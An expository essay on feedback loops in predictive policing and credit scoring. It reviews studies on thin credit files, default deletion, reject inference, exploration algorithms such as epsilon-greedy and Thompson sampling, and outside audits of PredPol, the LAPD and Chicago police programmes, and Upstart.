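Blattner and Nelson sorted credit files by how thin they were and whether they included a mortgage or past defaults. Differences in this mix accounted for 46 percent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 percent of the gap for low-income applicants. They did not separate the effect of thinness from that of the other two features, but their published shares allow a rough estimate. The gap for minority applicants would shrink by less than a tenth if they had thin files at the same rate as others, and by about a third if they instead had past defaults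 at the same rate.

Minority applicants were no more likely than others to have a thin file without missed payments (14 percent against 15), but they were more than twice as likely to have a thin file with a serious default (24 percent against 11). These figures use a broad definition of thin, which covers anyone with fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history, so they may understate the importance of very thin files. They still weaken the simplest account of the lending loop, in which refusals make files thin and thin files make scores inaccurate. Past defaults seem to explain more, and a refusal does not directly create them.

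The rest of the gap is largest among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict in the disadvantaged groups. They also tested whether unreported payday loans were responsible, but adding those records did not narrow the gap.

### What more accurate scores would change

Blattner and Nelson then built a model of mortgage lending to estimate the effects of more accurate scores. For this they needed the default rate among borrowers who were only just approved. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more there shortly before an exam. Blattner and Nelson estimated the rate from these extra loans. If ten extra loans bring three extra defaults, the rate is 30 percent.

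Comparing these borrowers with average ones shows how much lenders know about borrowers' risk. A lender with no useful information would approve people almost at random, so its marginal borrowers would be about as risky as its average ones. Blattner and Nelson use this comparison and the relationship between scores and defaults to estimate that the noise in scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulate which applicants would be approved if scores were equally precise for both groups.

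| Applicants | Approved now | Approved with equally precise scores | Approved now in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, equal precision would cut disparities by about half for disadvantaged groups. For approval rates, this is true only of minority applicants. For low-income applicants, equal precision would close less than a twentieth of the approval gap, and wrongful refusals would rise slightly while wrongful approvals would fall. The estimates for low-income applicants are also less reliable, because bank exams had a weaker effect on lending to them.

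Nearly half of the increase for minority applicants comes from fewer wrongful refusals. In the model, better information also lowers lenders' expected losses, which changes their break-even cut-off. But the simulation assumes more precise scores without identifying which extra data would produce them or how to collect those data.

### When an old default disappears

A past default could prolong its own effect if it led lenders to refuse loans that would help the borrower build a better record. Most rich countries limit how long credit bureaus can report a default, and researchers can test this idea by studying what happens when those limits change.

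In Sweden, credit bureaus must delete a late-payment mark after three years. Until October 2003, the leading bureau waited until the end of the third calendar year, so marks lasted about three and a half years on average. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) followed people before and after they lost their last mark. Their estimated chance of default fell by 14 points on a 100-point scale. They applied for nearly twice as many loans, and their total credit limit rose by at least half. Their borrowing had been flat or falling until then, so the mark was still restricting their credit after three years without a new one.

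It is less clear whether lenders were wrong to rely on such old marks. An earlier version of *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* reports that fewer than 27 percent of people whose marks were deleted defaulted again within two years. Most of them were safer than the mark implied, or became more careful once they had a good record to protect. But only about 7 percent of Swedes had a mark, so the group was probably still riskier than average. A lender that needs 80 percent of borrowers to repay might reasonably refuse a group in which 27 percent default. This comparison is rough, because Swedish marks also cover unpaid taxes and parking tickets.

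Deletion had some drawbacks. Banks demanded better scores after the government announced the change, and people whose marks disappeared sooner defaulted somewhat more often than those who had waited longer. But overall default risk in the population did not rise, and scores stayed better for at least two years after deletion. Bos and Nakamura contrast this with an American study in which former bankrupts' creditworthiness improved when their records disappeared but later fell back.

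### Effects on employment

Employers in Sweden can also see whether someone has a mark. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) used the same rule change to study pawnshop customers. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 kept the mark for three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 kept it for exactly three years. The rule change made little or no difference for people who defaulted late in the year. Comparing early and late defaulters in both years therefore separates the effect of the mark from general changes in the economy. All of them had defaulted before the government announced the new rule, so it could not have influenced their decision to default.

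In the published version, Bos and colleagues (2018) estimate that an extra year with a mark lowered employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. The fall in credit was only a quarter as large. Employment most likely fell because employers rejected applicants with marks. Banks could see how many marks a person had, and they increased lending only to people who had many removed at once. Employers could see only whether a person had any, and employment rose by about as much for people who had a few removed as for those who had many removed.

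This could create another loop, because people without jobs find it harder to repay. In the Mexican credit card experiment, losing a job made default 7.6 percentage points more likely over 18 months. If the effect were the same in Sweden, three fewer jobs per 100 people would cause only about 0.2 more defaults. The loop through employment would be weak, even though missing out on a job would still do substantial harm to the people affected.

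The employment effect may also depend on the kind of record. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, studied the removal of bankruptcy records in the United States. Borrowing rose substantially, but employment and earnings hardly changed. These records disappear only after seven to ten years, by which time many people may have found work despite them.

### Who pays when many defaults disappear

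In February 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults. The law covered everyone whose defaults added up to less than about $5,000. Banks could still see missed payments on bank loans through their regulator, but could no longer see missed payments on other debts, such as store cards.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) found in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* that borrowing by people with defaults rose 46 percent relative to borrowing by people without them. Part of that difference came from a fall in borrowing among people who had never defaulted, because banks could no longer tell them apart from those who had.

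To separate the gains from the losses, Liberman and colleagues predicted each person's risk with and without the deleted records. They used people whose predicted risk hardly changed as the comparison group.

| Change in predicted risk after deletion | Share of borrowers | Effect on new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | 16% | +11.8% |
| Changed by less than 15% | 32% | Comparison group |
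| Rose by at least 15% | 53% | −6.4% |

Total borrowing by the two affected groups fell 3.5 percent, or about $40 million over six months. The people who lost most tended to be poorer borrowers who had paid their debts but otherwise resembled those who had not. The median interest rate on small loans rose 5.3 percentage points from 26 percent, while rates on large loans did not change.

The old defaults therefore contained information about risk, and hiding them shifted part of their cost to people with clean records. But a default can predict future trouble partly because it leads lenders to refuse credit, so its accuracy as a predictor does not show that lenders treated people correctly. In an earlier version of the paper, Liberman and colleagues (2018) found that default costs changed only slightly as lending to each group rose or fell. The extra borrowers in the group that gained thus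 seem to have been about as risky as existing borrowers, though the estimates are imprecise.

### Applicants with no other loans

Deleting a default does not help someone with an empty file, and credit records cannot show whether that person would have repaid a loan.

In the two years after applying, 9 percent of the refused applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data had no credit account, compared with 0.3 percent of those accepted. Among refused applicants who wanted to buy a home, 13 percent had none.

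These missing outcomes have little effect on the estimated default rate for refused applicants as a whole. Of those with an account, 36 percent fell at least 90 days behind. The overall rate would be 33 percent if none of the 9 percent without an account would have done so, and 42 percent if all of them would have. But for that 9 percent, the records are consistent with any default rate from zero to 100 percent. To narrow that range, someone would have to lend to a random sample of them, as the South African lender did with some of the people it had first refused.

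## Correcting the data and exploring

An organisation that suspects a feedback loop can adjust its existing records or change some of its decisions to collect better data. Adjusting records is cheaper because it doesn't require patrolling a quiet district or lending to a doubtful applicant, but it works only where records exist.

### Filtering out the effect of extra patrols

Suppose police make 90 visits to one district and 10 to another, and find a crime on half of their visits to each. They record 45 crimes in the first district and 5 in the second, although crime is equally common in both. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, police would keep 10 percent of the first district's records and 90 percent of the second's, which leaves 4.5 in each.

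In the urn model, the dispatcher applies this filter by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ. If *x* is the share of red balls, the urn gains an average of λ₁x(1 − x) red balls and λ₂(1 − x)x black balls a day. Both terms contain x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates however the dispatcher splits the officer's time. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the patrol shares settle at 47.6 and 52.4 percent.

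The filter is a wasteful form of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of having been collected. Weighting divides the 45 records by 0.9 and the 5 by 0.1, which gives 50 for each district. It uses all 50 records, while the filter keeps about nine. The filter's advantage is that police can apply it to the data they feed into any forecasting software without changing the software.

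The weighting works for more than two districts but the second-ball rule does not, although Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend to that case. If nine districts have a crime rate of 10 percent and a tenth has 11 percent, the tenth should get 11 percent of patrols, but under the second-ball rule it ends up with 17 percent. When every district has a small share of the balls, the second ball nearly always differs from the first, so the rule discards few records from any district. Police would instead have to keep each district's records at a rate inversely proportional to its patrols.

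Residents' reports do not depend on where the officer went, so the filter does not apply to them. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the district that had no patrol that day. In their model, either change alone would produce the correct shares, but the two together overcorrect slightly. In the Oakland example with equal weights, the busiest district would get 55.2 percent of patrols instead of 56.7 percent.

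### The filter's test on PredPol

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's formula with Oakland data. On each simulated day, the formula used the previous 180 days of records to forecast crime in two districts, and the officer went to one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its forecast. They ran each version 300 times, simulating one year in each run.

Without the filter, the busiest district's share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. With the filter, it still fluctuated, but around the correct level. The results were similar when the data included residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues show these results in charts and give no average error, so it is hard to tell how far a typical run was from the correct level.

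The filter depends on the district being chosen by chance. Real PredPol maps rank the squares, so the top squares are certain to be on the map and the rest have no chance. The filter would discard every discovery from the top squares, and there would be none from the others. Weighting would also fail, because it would divide by zero for the squares left off the map.

A very small chance of a visit is almost as bad. Suppose an officer has a 1 percent chance of visiting a district on any given day and finds a crime on 10 percent of visits. The officer will find nothing there in 69 percent of years. If the officer finds one crime in a year, weighting counts it as 100 crimes, although daily visits would have found about 37. The estimate is right on average but nearly useless for any single year.

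The filter also cannot correct for biased discovery. Suppose the two districts in the first example have equal drug crime, but it happens outdoors in the first and indoors in the second. Officers therefore record it on 50 percent of visits to the first and 25 percent of visits to the second, which gives 45 and 2.5 recorded offences. The filter would remove the effect of the extra visits and leave 4.5 and 2.25, but the first count would still be twice the second because officers see outdoor crime more often.

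The weights must also reflect where officers actually went. In Plainfield, where officers responded to fewer than 2 percent of PredPol's predictions, weights based on those predictions would be badly wrong. Reweighting also cannot fill the gap in the data left by deterrence because, as *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) points out, police have no record of crimes that people planned but did not commit.

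### Requiring equal patrols

Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, leave the records alone and change what the formula optimises. Normally, statisticians choose the parameters that make the recorded crimes most likely. Mohler and Raje's team instead maximise

log-likelihood − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

Here pₘ is the average share of racial group *m* that lives in the day's hot spots, and the sum covers every pair of groups. The number χ sets how much equal patrols matter relative to fitting the data.

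They fitted the model to Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and tested it on 2013, choosing 50 hot spots a day for each of four crime types. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. The penalty made patrols nearly equal for robbery and vehicle theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more than white residents.

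The penalty greatly reduced measured accuracy. Depending on the crime type, the ordinary model's hot spots captured 30 to 250 percent more recorded crime than the penalised model's. The penalised model's hot spots still captured at least six times as much as randomly chosen squares would have.

How much of that loss matters depends on whether the records are accurate. If they exaggerate crime in minority neighbourhoods, some of the lost accuracy was only agreement with biased data. If they are right, the penalty takes patrols away from places where more people are victims of crime, as Mohler and colleagues acknowledge. The second possibility deserves particular weight here because victims report most burglaries, robberies and vehicle thefts. The penalty cannot show which is true, because it pushes towards equal patrols whatever the true crime rates are. Mohler and Brantingham, two of the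 paper's five authors, co-founded PredPol.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Weighting has the same limitation in lending. A lender can give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants, but it has no repayment outcomes for the kinds of applicants it always refuses. Lenders can use reject inference to estimate these missing outcomes.

The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a default. Hard cut-off augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted borrowers, and labels those above a chosen level of risk as defaults. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and randomly labels some in each band as defaults, usually at a higher rate than for accepted borrowers with similar scores. Self-learning labels only the refused applicants with the most confident predictions, retrains the model on those labels and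 repeats the process.

Most of these methods rely on the model whose mistakes they are meant to correct. Suppose a model estimates that a group has a 30 percent risk of default when the true figure is 15 percent. If the cut-off is 20 percent, the lender labels all 1,000 refused applicants from the group as defaults, although 850 of them would have repaid. The retrained model then rates the group as even riskier, but the lender has observed no new borrowers.

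Kozodoi and colleagues designed a version of self-learning to limit this problem. It first sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from accepted borrowers, because the model's predictions about them are least reliable. It also sets aside those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels a few of the rest, and a more powerful model makes the lending decisions. The researchers tested the methods on the 1,967 applicants whom the micro-lender had approved at random.

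| Treatment of refused applicants | Pairs ranked correctly | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaults | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Reweight accepted borrowers | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Their method would prevent about 18 bad loans per 1,000, while the older methods barely helped or made things worse. In their simulation, where they knew every applicant's outcome, the method recovered only about a quarter of the loss caused by training only on accepted borrowers.

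A lender without a random sample could easily choose the wrong method. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same loans, compared results on accepted borrowers with results on the random sample. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter raised the share of pairs the model ranked correctly from 73.0 to 73.3 percent among accepted borrowers, but cut it from 80.1 to 68.0 percent on the random sample. Across 28 versions of self-learning, performance on accepted borrowers was essentially uncorrelated with performance on the random sample.

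In the 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues find that better testing is worth more than better training. Their test uses old credit scores to give each refused applicant a probability of default, draws random outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averages the results. This cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimate that it could raise profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, against 2.1 cents for the new training method. (They also report a gain of $29.27 on a $375 loan, which is 7.8 cents per dollar and so exceeds their own maximum.)

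But the old scores could contain the mistake the lender needs to find. If they overestimate one group's risk, the simulated outcomes will include too many defaults in that group, and the test will support refusing its members. Kozodoi and colleagues show that the test tolerates random errors and an overall shift in the scores, but they do not examine errors confined to one group.

### Two exploration algorithms

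The alternative to guessing is to take some decisions that the current estimates do not favour and observe the outcomes. Epsilon-greedy is the simplest algorithm for doing this:

1. Choose a small probability ε, such as 5 percent.
2. For each decision, choose at random with probability ε. Otherwise, take the option with the best current estimate.
3. Record the outcome and update the estimate.

Epsilon-greedy explores just as often after a million observations as after ten, unless someone lowers ε. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for medical trials in 1933, explores less as the evidence grows:

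1. For each option, keep a probability distribution over its true success rate.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Take the option with the highest value. A lender would approve the loan if the value drawn for that applicant's group is above the break-even rate.
4. Record the outcome and update the distribution.

The lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 80 percent and has seen seven of ten trial borrowers repay would stop lending to the group if it followed a fixed rule. If it initially considered every repayment rate equally likely, Thompson sampling would approve the next applicant with a probability of 16 percent, because that is the probability that the true rate is above 80 percent. If 70 of 100 borrowers had repaid, the probability would be below 1 percent.

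### Exploring with patrols

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, study a police force that learns only from its own arrests. In their main model, each officer catches one offender if there are enough offenders. If ten officers make seven arrests, the force knows there were seven offenders, but if they make ten, it knows only that there were at least ten.

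Under one definition, an allocation of police officers is fair if offenders have about the same chance of arrest in every district. Without assumptions about how crime varies from day to day, a force could guarantee this only by sending each district in turn at least half as many officers as the district has residents. A smaller deployment could not distinguish between two districts that look identical on ordinary days but differ on rare days with huge numbers of offences.

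Elzayn and colleagues avoid this by assuming that daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, which is fully determined by its average. If all ten officers make an arrest on half of the days, the average must be about 9.7 offenders a day. Each day, their algorithm estimates every district's average and works out the best fair allocation. If that allocation would leave any district with no officers, the algorithm uses the previous day's instead, so data keep arriving from every district. The estimates account for how many officers went to each district, which prevents a runaway loop.

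A simulation of 2,000 days in Philadelphia's 21 police districts used reported crimes as the true crimes. With 500 officers, the allocation settled close to the best fair allocation well before the end. The algorithm underestimated crime in every district, but by similar proportions, so it still divided the officers correctly. The simulation assumed that patrols deter nobody and that officers never miss an available offender.

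Exploration is much harder at PredPol's scale. Jabri's data cover 8,224 map squares. If police sent ten patrols a day to random squares, they would visit each square about once every 27 months. A department could learn about neighbourhoods this way but not individual blocks.

### Exploring with loans

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that a cautious start can keep a lender from finding a good lending rule. In their simulation, a new bank lends only to people above some credit score, observes 10,000 applicants and fits a model to the repayments. If the first cut-off is 650 or higher, the resulting lending rule is almost useless however much data the bank collects. They also prove that a lender that starts out too strict and changes its rule only when loans go wrong never reaches the best rule if all its borrowers repay.

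Their solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank can then weight each outcome by the inverse of that chance, just as police can weight discoveries by the inverse of the chance of a visit. Approving every hundredth applicant who would otherwise be refused also works, so the choice need not be random. Kilbertus and colleagues report that *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) also concludes that the best decisions include some randomness, though it assumes that an applicant's recorded features fully determine the outcome.

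One of Kilbertus and colleagues' policies approves every applicant the model predicts will be profitable, because refusing good applicants at random would be wasteful. An applicant just below the cut-off has nearly a 50 percent chance of approval, and the chance falls towards zero for riskier applicants. The researchers tested their policies on records of criminal defendants in Florida, with release in place of a loan. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had the better total. The exploring policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white defendants and others.

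A lender can reduce the cost further by exploring only near its cut-off. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose limiting how often the lender explores and how far below the cut-off it goes. For example, a lender with a cut-off of 660 might approve one in 20 applicants who score between 620 and 660. It updates the cut-off and the lower limit as it learns which borrowers repay. Yang and colleagues prove that this corrects the initial error if each group's scores have a single peak.

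Another suggestion is to offer a small loan or a low-limit card before a larger loan. This costs less, but the lender also learns less, because someone who repays a small loan might default on a big one.

Bounded exploration does little for credit-invisible applicants, because someone with no score is neither near the cut-off nor far from it.

### What 50 trial loans cost

Suppose again that a loan earns 20 if the borrower repays and loses 80 otherwise. A lender makes 50 trial loans to a group it has been refusing. If the true repayment rate is 70 percent, the lender loses an average of 10 per loan, or 500 in total. If the rate is 85 percent, the trial earns 250, and each later loan to the group earns an average of 5.

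Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the better outcome is and how many people will apply later. If the lender continues only when at least 40 of the 50 borrowers repay, it has an 88 percent chance of continuing with the good group and an 8 percent chance of continuing with the bad one. If the lender initially thinks the two groups are equally likely, the trial breaks even on average with about 70 later applicants. If it puts the chance of the good group at one in four, the trial needs about 615 later applicants to break even.

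Exploration is therefore least profitable for small groups, which are also the ones a lender is likely to know least about.

### Who bears the cost

The lender's accounts don't include the harm to borrowers. If the group repays 70 percent of the time, 15 of the 50 trial borrowers default. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, each of them would lose 150 points from their credit score, even though the group's average score would rise by 7.5 points because the other 35 repay.

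A lender can limit this harm by keeping trial loans small, checking that the payments are affordable, and writing off the debt if the borrower cannot pay. But if borrowers know that the lender will forgive the debt, their repayment no longer shows how they would handle an ordinary loan.

Exploratory patrols can harm people both in the squares they leave and in the squares they visit. A square that loses a patrol loses some deterrence. Judging by Jabri's estimate, moving one of a district's 24 boxes to a random square on every day shift for a year would mean about one more serious crime in the district, minus any that the patrol prevented in its new location. People in the random square may face stops and searches that local crime would not justify. Police could tell officers on these patrols to record what they see without making extra stops. They would then need to analyse those records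 separately, because ordinary patrols find some offences only by stopping people.

Consent is easier to obtain in lending than in policing. A lender can tell applicants that it approves some people as a test. The South African lender did not tell its applicants that chance had played a part. Telling them might have changed how they repaid, but it would have let them decide whether to take part. Nobody can opt out of a patrol in their street, so agreement would have to come from elected officials or the community. Kilbertus and colleagues consider full randomisation unethical in criminal justice, where it would mean releasing defendants "by a coin flip", and say that even limited randomisation needs a wider ethical debate.

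Another objection to random approval is that two identical applicants could get different answers. A fixed cut-off treats them alike, but if the lender's estimates are wrong, it can lead the lender to refuse a whole group of creditworthy people indefinitely. Randomness is easier to defend when lenders use it only to approve people they would otherwise refuse, because nobody loses a loan they would have had. This defence works less well for patrols, because sending an officer to one place means taking the officer from another.

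### Whether anyone does this

The South African lender and the micro-lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' studies both approved some applicants at random. Such samples are rare, and Kozodoi and colleagues name only one other group of researchers with similar data. Special purpose credit programmes, which lend to underserved groups, could also supply some of the missing outcomes.

Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues call random approvals very costly, and a rough calculation supports this. In the random sample, 66 percent of the loans went bad. If the loans had the size and interest rate that the 2024 paper assumes, and the lender lost half the money owed on each bad loan, it would lose about $80 per randomly approved loan, or $158,000 in total. Spread over the 39,579 applicants the lender accepted in the ordinary way, that is about $4 each. By the paper's estimate, the new training method would earn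 back about $3 of that $4, before any gain from choosing a better cut-off.

Clear examples from policing are harder to find. The random variation in Philadelphia's software was meant to relieve officers' boredom, and both maps in the Los Angeles trial sent officers to places where the police already expected crime.

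## Outside audits, independent measurement and law

A police force or lender in a feedback loop has little reason to pay for random patrols or trial loans, because its decisions appear right in its own records. Someone else may have to look for the loop. An outside audit is done by a body that neither built nor operates the system, ideally with data the system did not produce.

### What an auditor needs

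Auditors usually check whether forecasts match later records, or whether groups receive different treatment. A system can pass both checks and still be wrong about the people it rejects. Suppose a lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 80 percent gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 400 from each. In both groups 95 percent of the borrowers repay, as the model predicted, so an auditor who looks at approval rates and accuracy finds nothing wrong. But if 60 percent of the rejected applicants in the first group would have repaid, and 90 percent in the second, the lender could have made a profit by lending to the 600 people it rejected in the second group.

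Checks for disparities can also raise false alarms. A lender may approve fewer people in one group because its members default more often, and a district may get more patrols because it has more burglaries. Neither gap shows that earlier decisions shaped the data.

An auditor needs outcomes that the system did not select. In policing, these can come from a victim survey like Bogotá's. In lending, they can come from other lenders' records of the people the audited lender refused. Blattner and Nelson found such records for nearly all refused mortgage applicants.

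An auditor also needs to know what the system decided and how people acted on it. For a patrol system, the auditor needs the old forecasts, the movements of police cars, and a label on each crime record showing whether an officer discovered the offence or a resident reported it. The auditor can then rerun past forecasts without the offences that officers discovered while following the map. If 20 of a district's 24 boxes stay where they were, those discoveries explain the placement of at most four. The rerun would miss deterrence and any extra reports residents made because officers were nearby. For a lender, the auditor needs a record of every refusal, the model and cut-off in force that day, and any case in which staff overruled the score.

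Finally, the auditor has to be able to repeat the audit. Suppose a district has 30 percent of a city's crime, according to a survey, and gets 36 percent of its patrols. Biased old records or a commander's deliberate choice could explain the gap. If two years later the district still has 30 percent of the crime but gets 45 percent of the patrols, a replay can test whether the patrols' own records widened the gap. Lenders' models usually predict default within two years, so an auditor would have to follow refused applicants for about that long.

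### Los Angeles: patrol logs that disagreed

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, asked its inspector general to review PredPol and the Operation LASER programme. LASER marked zones with a lot of gun crime and kept lists of people whom police considered chronic offenders. For the resulting *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the inspector general's staff searched the police databases themselves, visited eight police areas and downloaded a month of data from trackers in patrol cars.

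The scoring rule for the list of people contained a feedback loop. Each police area ranked candidates by points and listed at least the top 12. Someone got five points for belonging to a gang, five for being on parole or probation, and one for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. From 2017, each arrest for a violent crime also added five. Officers received bulletins about the people on the list so they could look for them. If they stopped one of these people and filled in an interview card, the card could add a point and help keep that person on the list. Five contacts counted as much as one arrest for a violent crime, and several people had between 20 and 45 contact points.

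It is unclear how often this happened. Police staff said that only cards mentioning a gun in the underlying incident counted, although no written rule defined the term. Most people had fewer than five contacts, and officers who tried to check on or contact someone failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. The inspector general could not tell whether the programme had prompted the activity in about half of the database's 2,250 entries. The database also lacked the dates on which people joined or left the list, so nobody could compare contacts before and after listing. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, apparently because officers had suggested them informally.

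The department kept two conflicting logs of the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes, one from codes officers typed in and the other from the trackers. For 2018, the typed codes showed 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and 9 in Harbor, while the trackers showed 901 and 373. Correcting crime records for patrols requires dividing the number of offences discovered by patrol time, which is impossible with logs that disagree this much. If officers had discovered the same number of offences in each area, Harbor's hourly rate would be about 430 times Devonshire's according to the typed codes, but 2.4 times according to the trackers.

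The tracker data had faults too. The box with the most visits in January 2019 (458) contained a police building. About three-quarters of all visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests officers were often just driving past. The inspector general concluded that PredPol's effect on communities seemed limited and declined to say whether it had reduced crime. Citywide, typed hours in the boxes rose 41 percent in a year while vehicle crime fell 3 percent, but many other things could have caused that fall.

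The review did not test for a feedback loop or use a survey of victims. By then Los Angeles used PredPol only for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. Victims often report these crimes, so offences discovered by officers were unlikely to distort the forecasts much. The loop in the list of people was more worth examining, and the department proposed to drop gang membership and police contacts from the rules for choosing who went on it.

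Courthouse News reported that the department would go further, ending the list and reworking its strategies for high-crime places. In October 2019, seven months after the review, police leaders also announced changes to PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Chief Michel Moore still defended location-based strategies.

### Chicago: a list that nobody kept up to date

Chicago police began scoring people in 2012 to find those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied the first version of the resulting Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people in March 2013. The researchers, who had also evaluated the Shreveport trial, received police files on 873,281 people with arrest records.

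The first model counted how often someone had been arrested alongside a person who later became a homicide victim, or alongside a co-arrestee of such a person. Because police were unwilling to choose at random who went on the list, the researchers compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores and arrest histories. The unlisted people had been left off partly because some districts had more high scorers than others.

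Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases. Commanders had received little guidance on what else to do with it, and nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the police management presentations the researchers observed.

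Being on a list seems to have changed a person's police record, which is rare evidence about the first step of a loop. Later versions of the score counted arrests for violence and illegal weapons, so an extra arrest could have raised the score. The evidence is not conclusive, because police staff had chosen the names partly from their own intelligence, and the people they picked may have been more likely to be arrested anyway. An arrest can also be justified if the person committed a shooting that police would otherwise have left unsolved.

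The second review, the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), came after the police had decided to abandon the programme. Staff examined the last two of six versions using internal dashboards, arrest reports and interviews. They found that police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. New arrests could not raise anyone's score during that period, so a runaway loop through the scores was impossible. But people with high scores also kept them, even if they were not arrested again.

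The data were selective from the start. Everyone arrested in the four years before a calculation got a score, even for a minor offence, and by July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims. An arrest counted as evidence of a crime even if the courts had dismissed the case. People whom police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges the next time.

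The inspector general also found that senior police staff were mistaken in saying that no outside agency could see the scores. The sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received some. Officers had also been writing scores into arrest reports since March 2015. An auditor looking for a feedback loop would therefore have had to trace decisions by several agencies, none of which had instructions on how to use the scores.

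Both reviews came too late to correct the version they examined. When RAND published its study of version 1, the police replied that they were already using version 5, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. A replay would also have been difficult, because in August 2019 the police still did not have the algorithm, which belonged to a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list only after a long legal fight, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The $3.8 million in federal grants ran out in September 2019, and the programme closed on 1 November.

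### Why police forces gave up PredPol

No city that dropped or refused PredPol said it had measured a feedback loop. Motherboard reported why police in Oakland and Richmond decided against the software, but Milpitas police did not return its calls. Los Angeles and Santa Cruz announced and explained their decisions in 2020.

| City | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Milpitas | Left in 2014, one year into a three-year contract | None given |
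| Oakland | Withdrew its funding request in April 2015 | Risk to public trust and of more unequal stops |
| Richmond | Left in 2016, halfway through a three-year contract | No measurable effect on crime |
| Los Angeles | Stopped in April 2020 | Budget pressure during the pandemic |
| Santa Cruz | Banned predictive policing in June 2020 | Racial bias |

Oakland's decision came before Lum and Isaac published their simulation of the city. Tim Birch, the police department's head of research, had asked for money for the software. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, argued that it could focus police attention on certain neighbourhoods and damage trust in a force with a history of scandals. Birch came to agree, and told Motherboard that predictive policing might reduce crime further but that the unintended consequences would be "even more damaging".

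Richmond's spokesman said it was hard to judge the software from police records. If officers visited a box the software had flagged and nothing happened, they might have prevented a crime, or there might have been none to prevent. Brantingham, the PredPol co-founder, said he did not understand why departments had left, since the software only showed them where risk was highest and they could decide how to respond. That is a fair account of the product, but it means each department has to find out for itself whether its response is distorting its data.

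Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first customers, has an ordinance that lets the city council approve predictive policing technology in future if peer-reviewed research supports it and the council finds that it will not perpetuate bias. To meet both conditions with regard to feedback loops, a supplier would need the kind of independent data and patrol logs that Los Angeles lacked.

A police department that gives up the software still has its old crime records, but once it stops saving forecasts, auditors have fewer of them to replay. Rules on what police must save are patchy. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that US state legislatures and police departments are still writing theirs.

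### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted applications that differed only in where the applicant had studied. It reported that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid more for a loan than a graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor it independently. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

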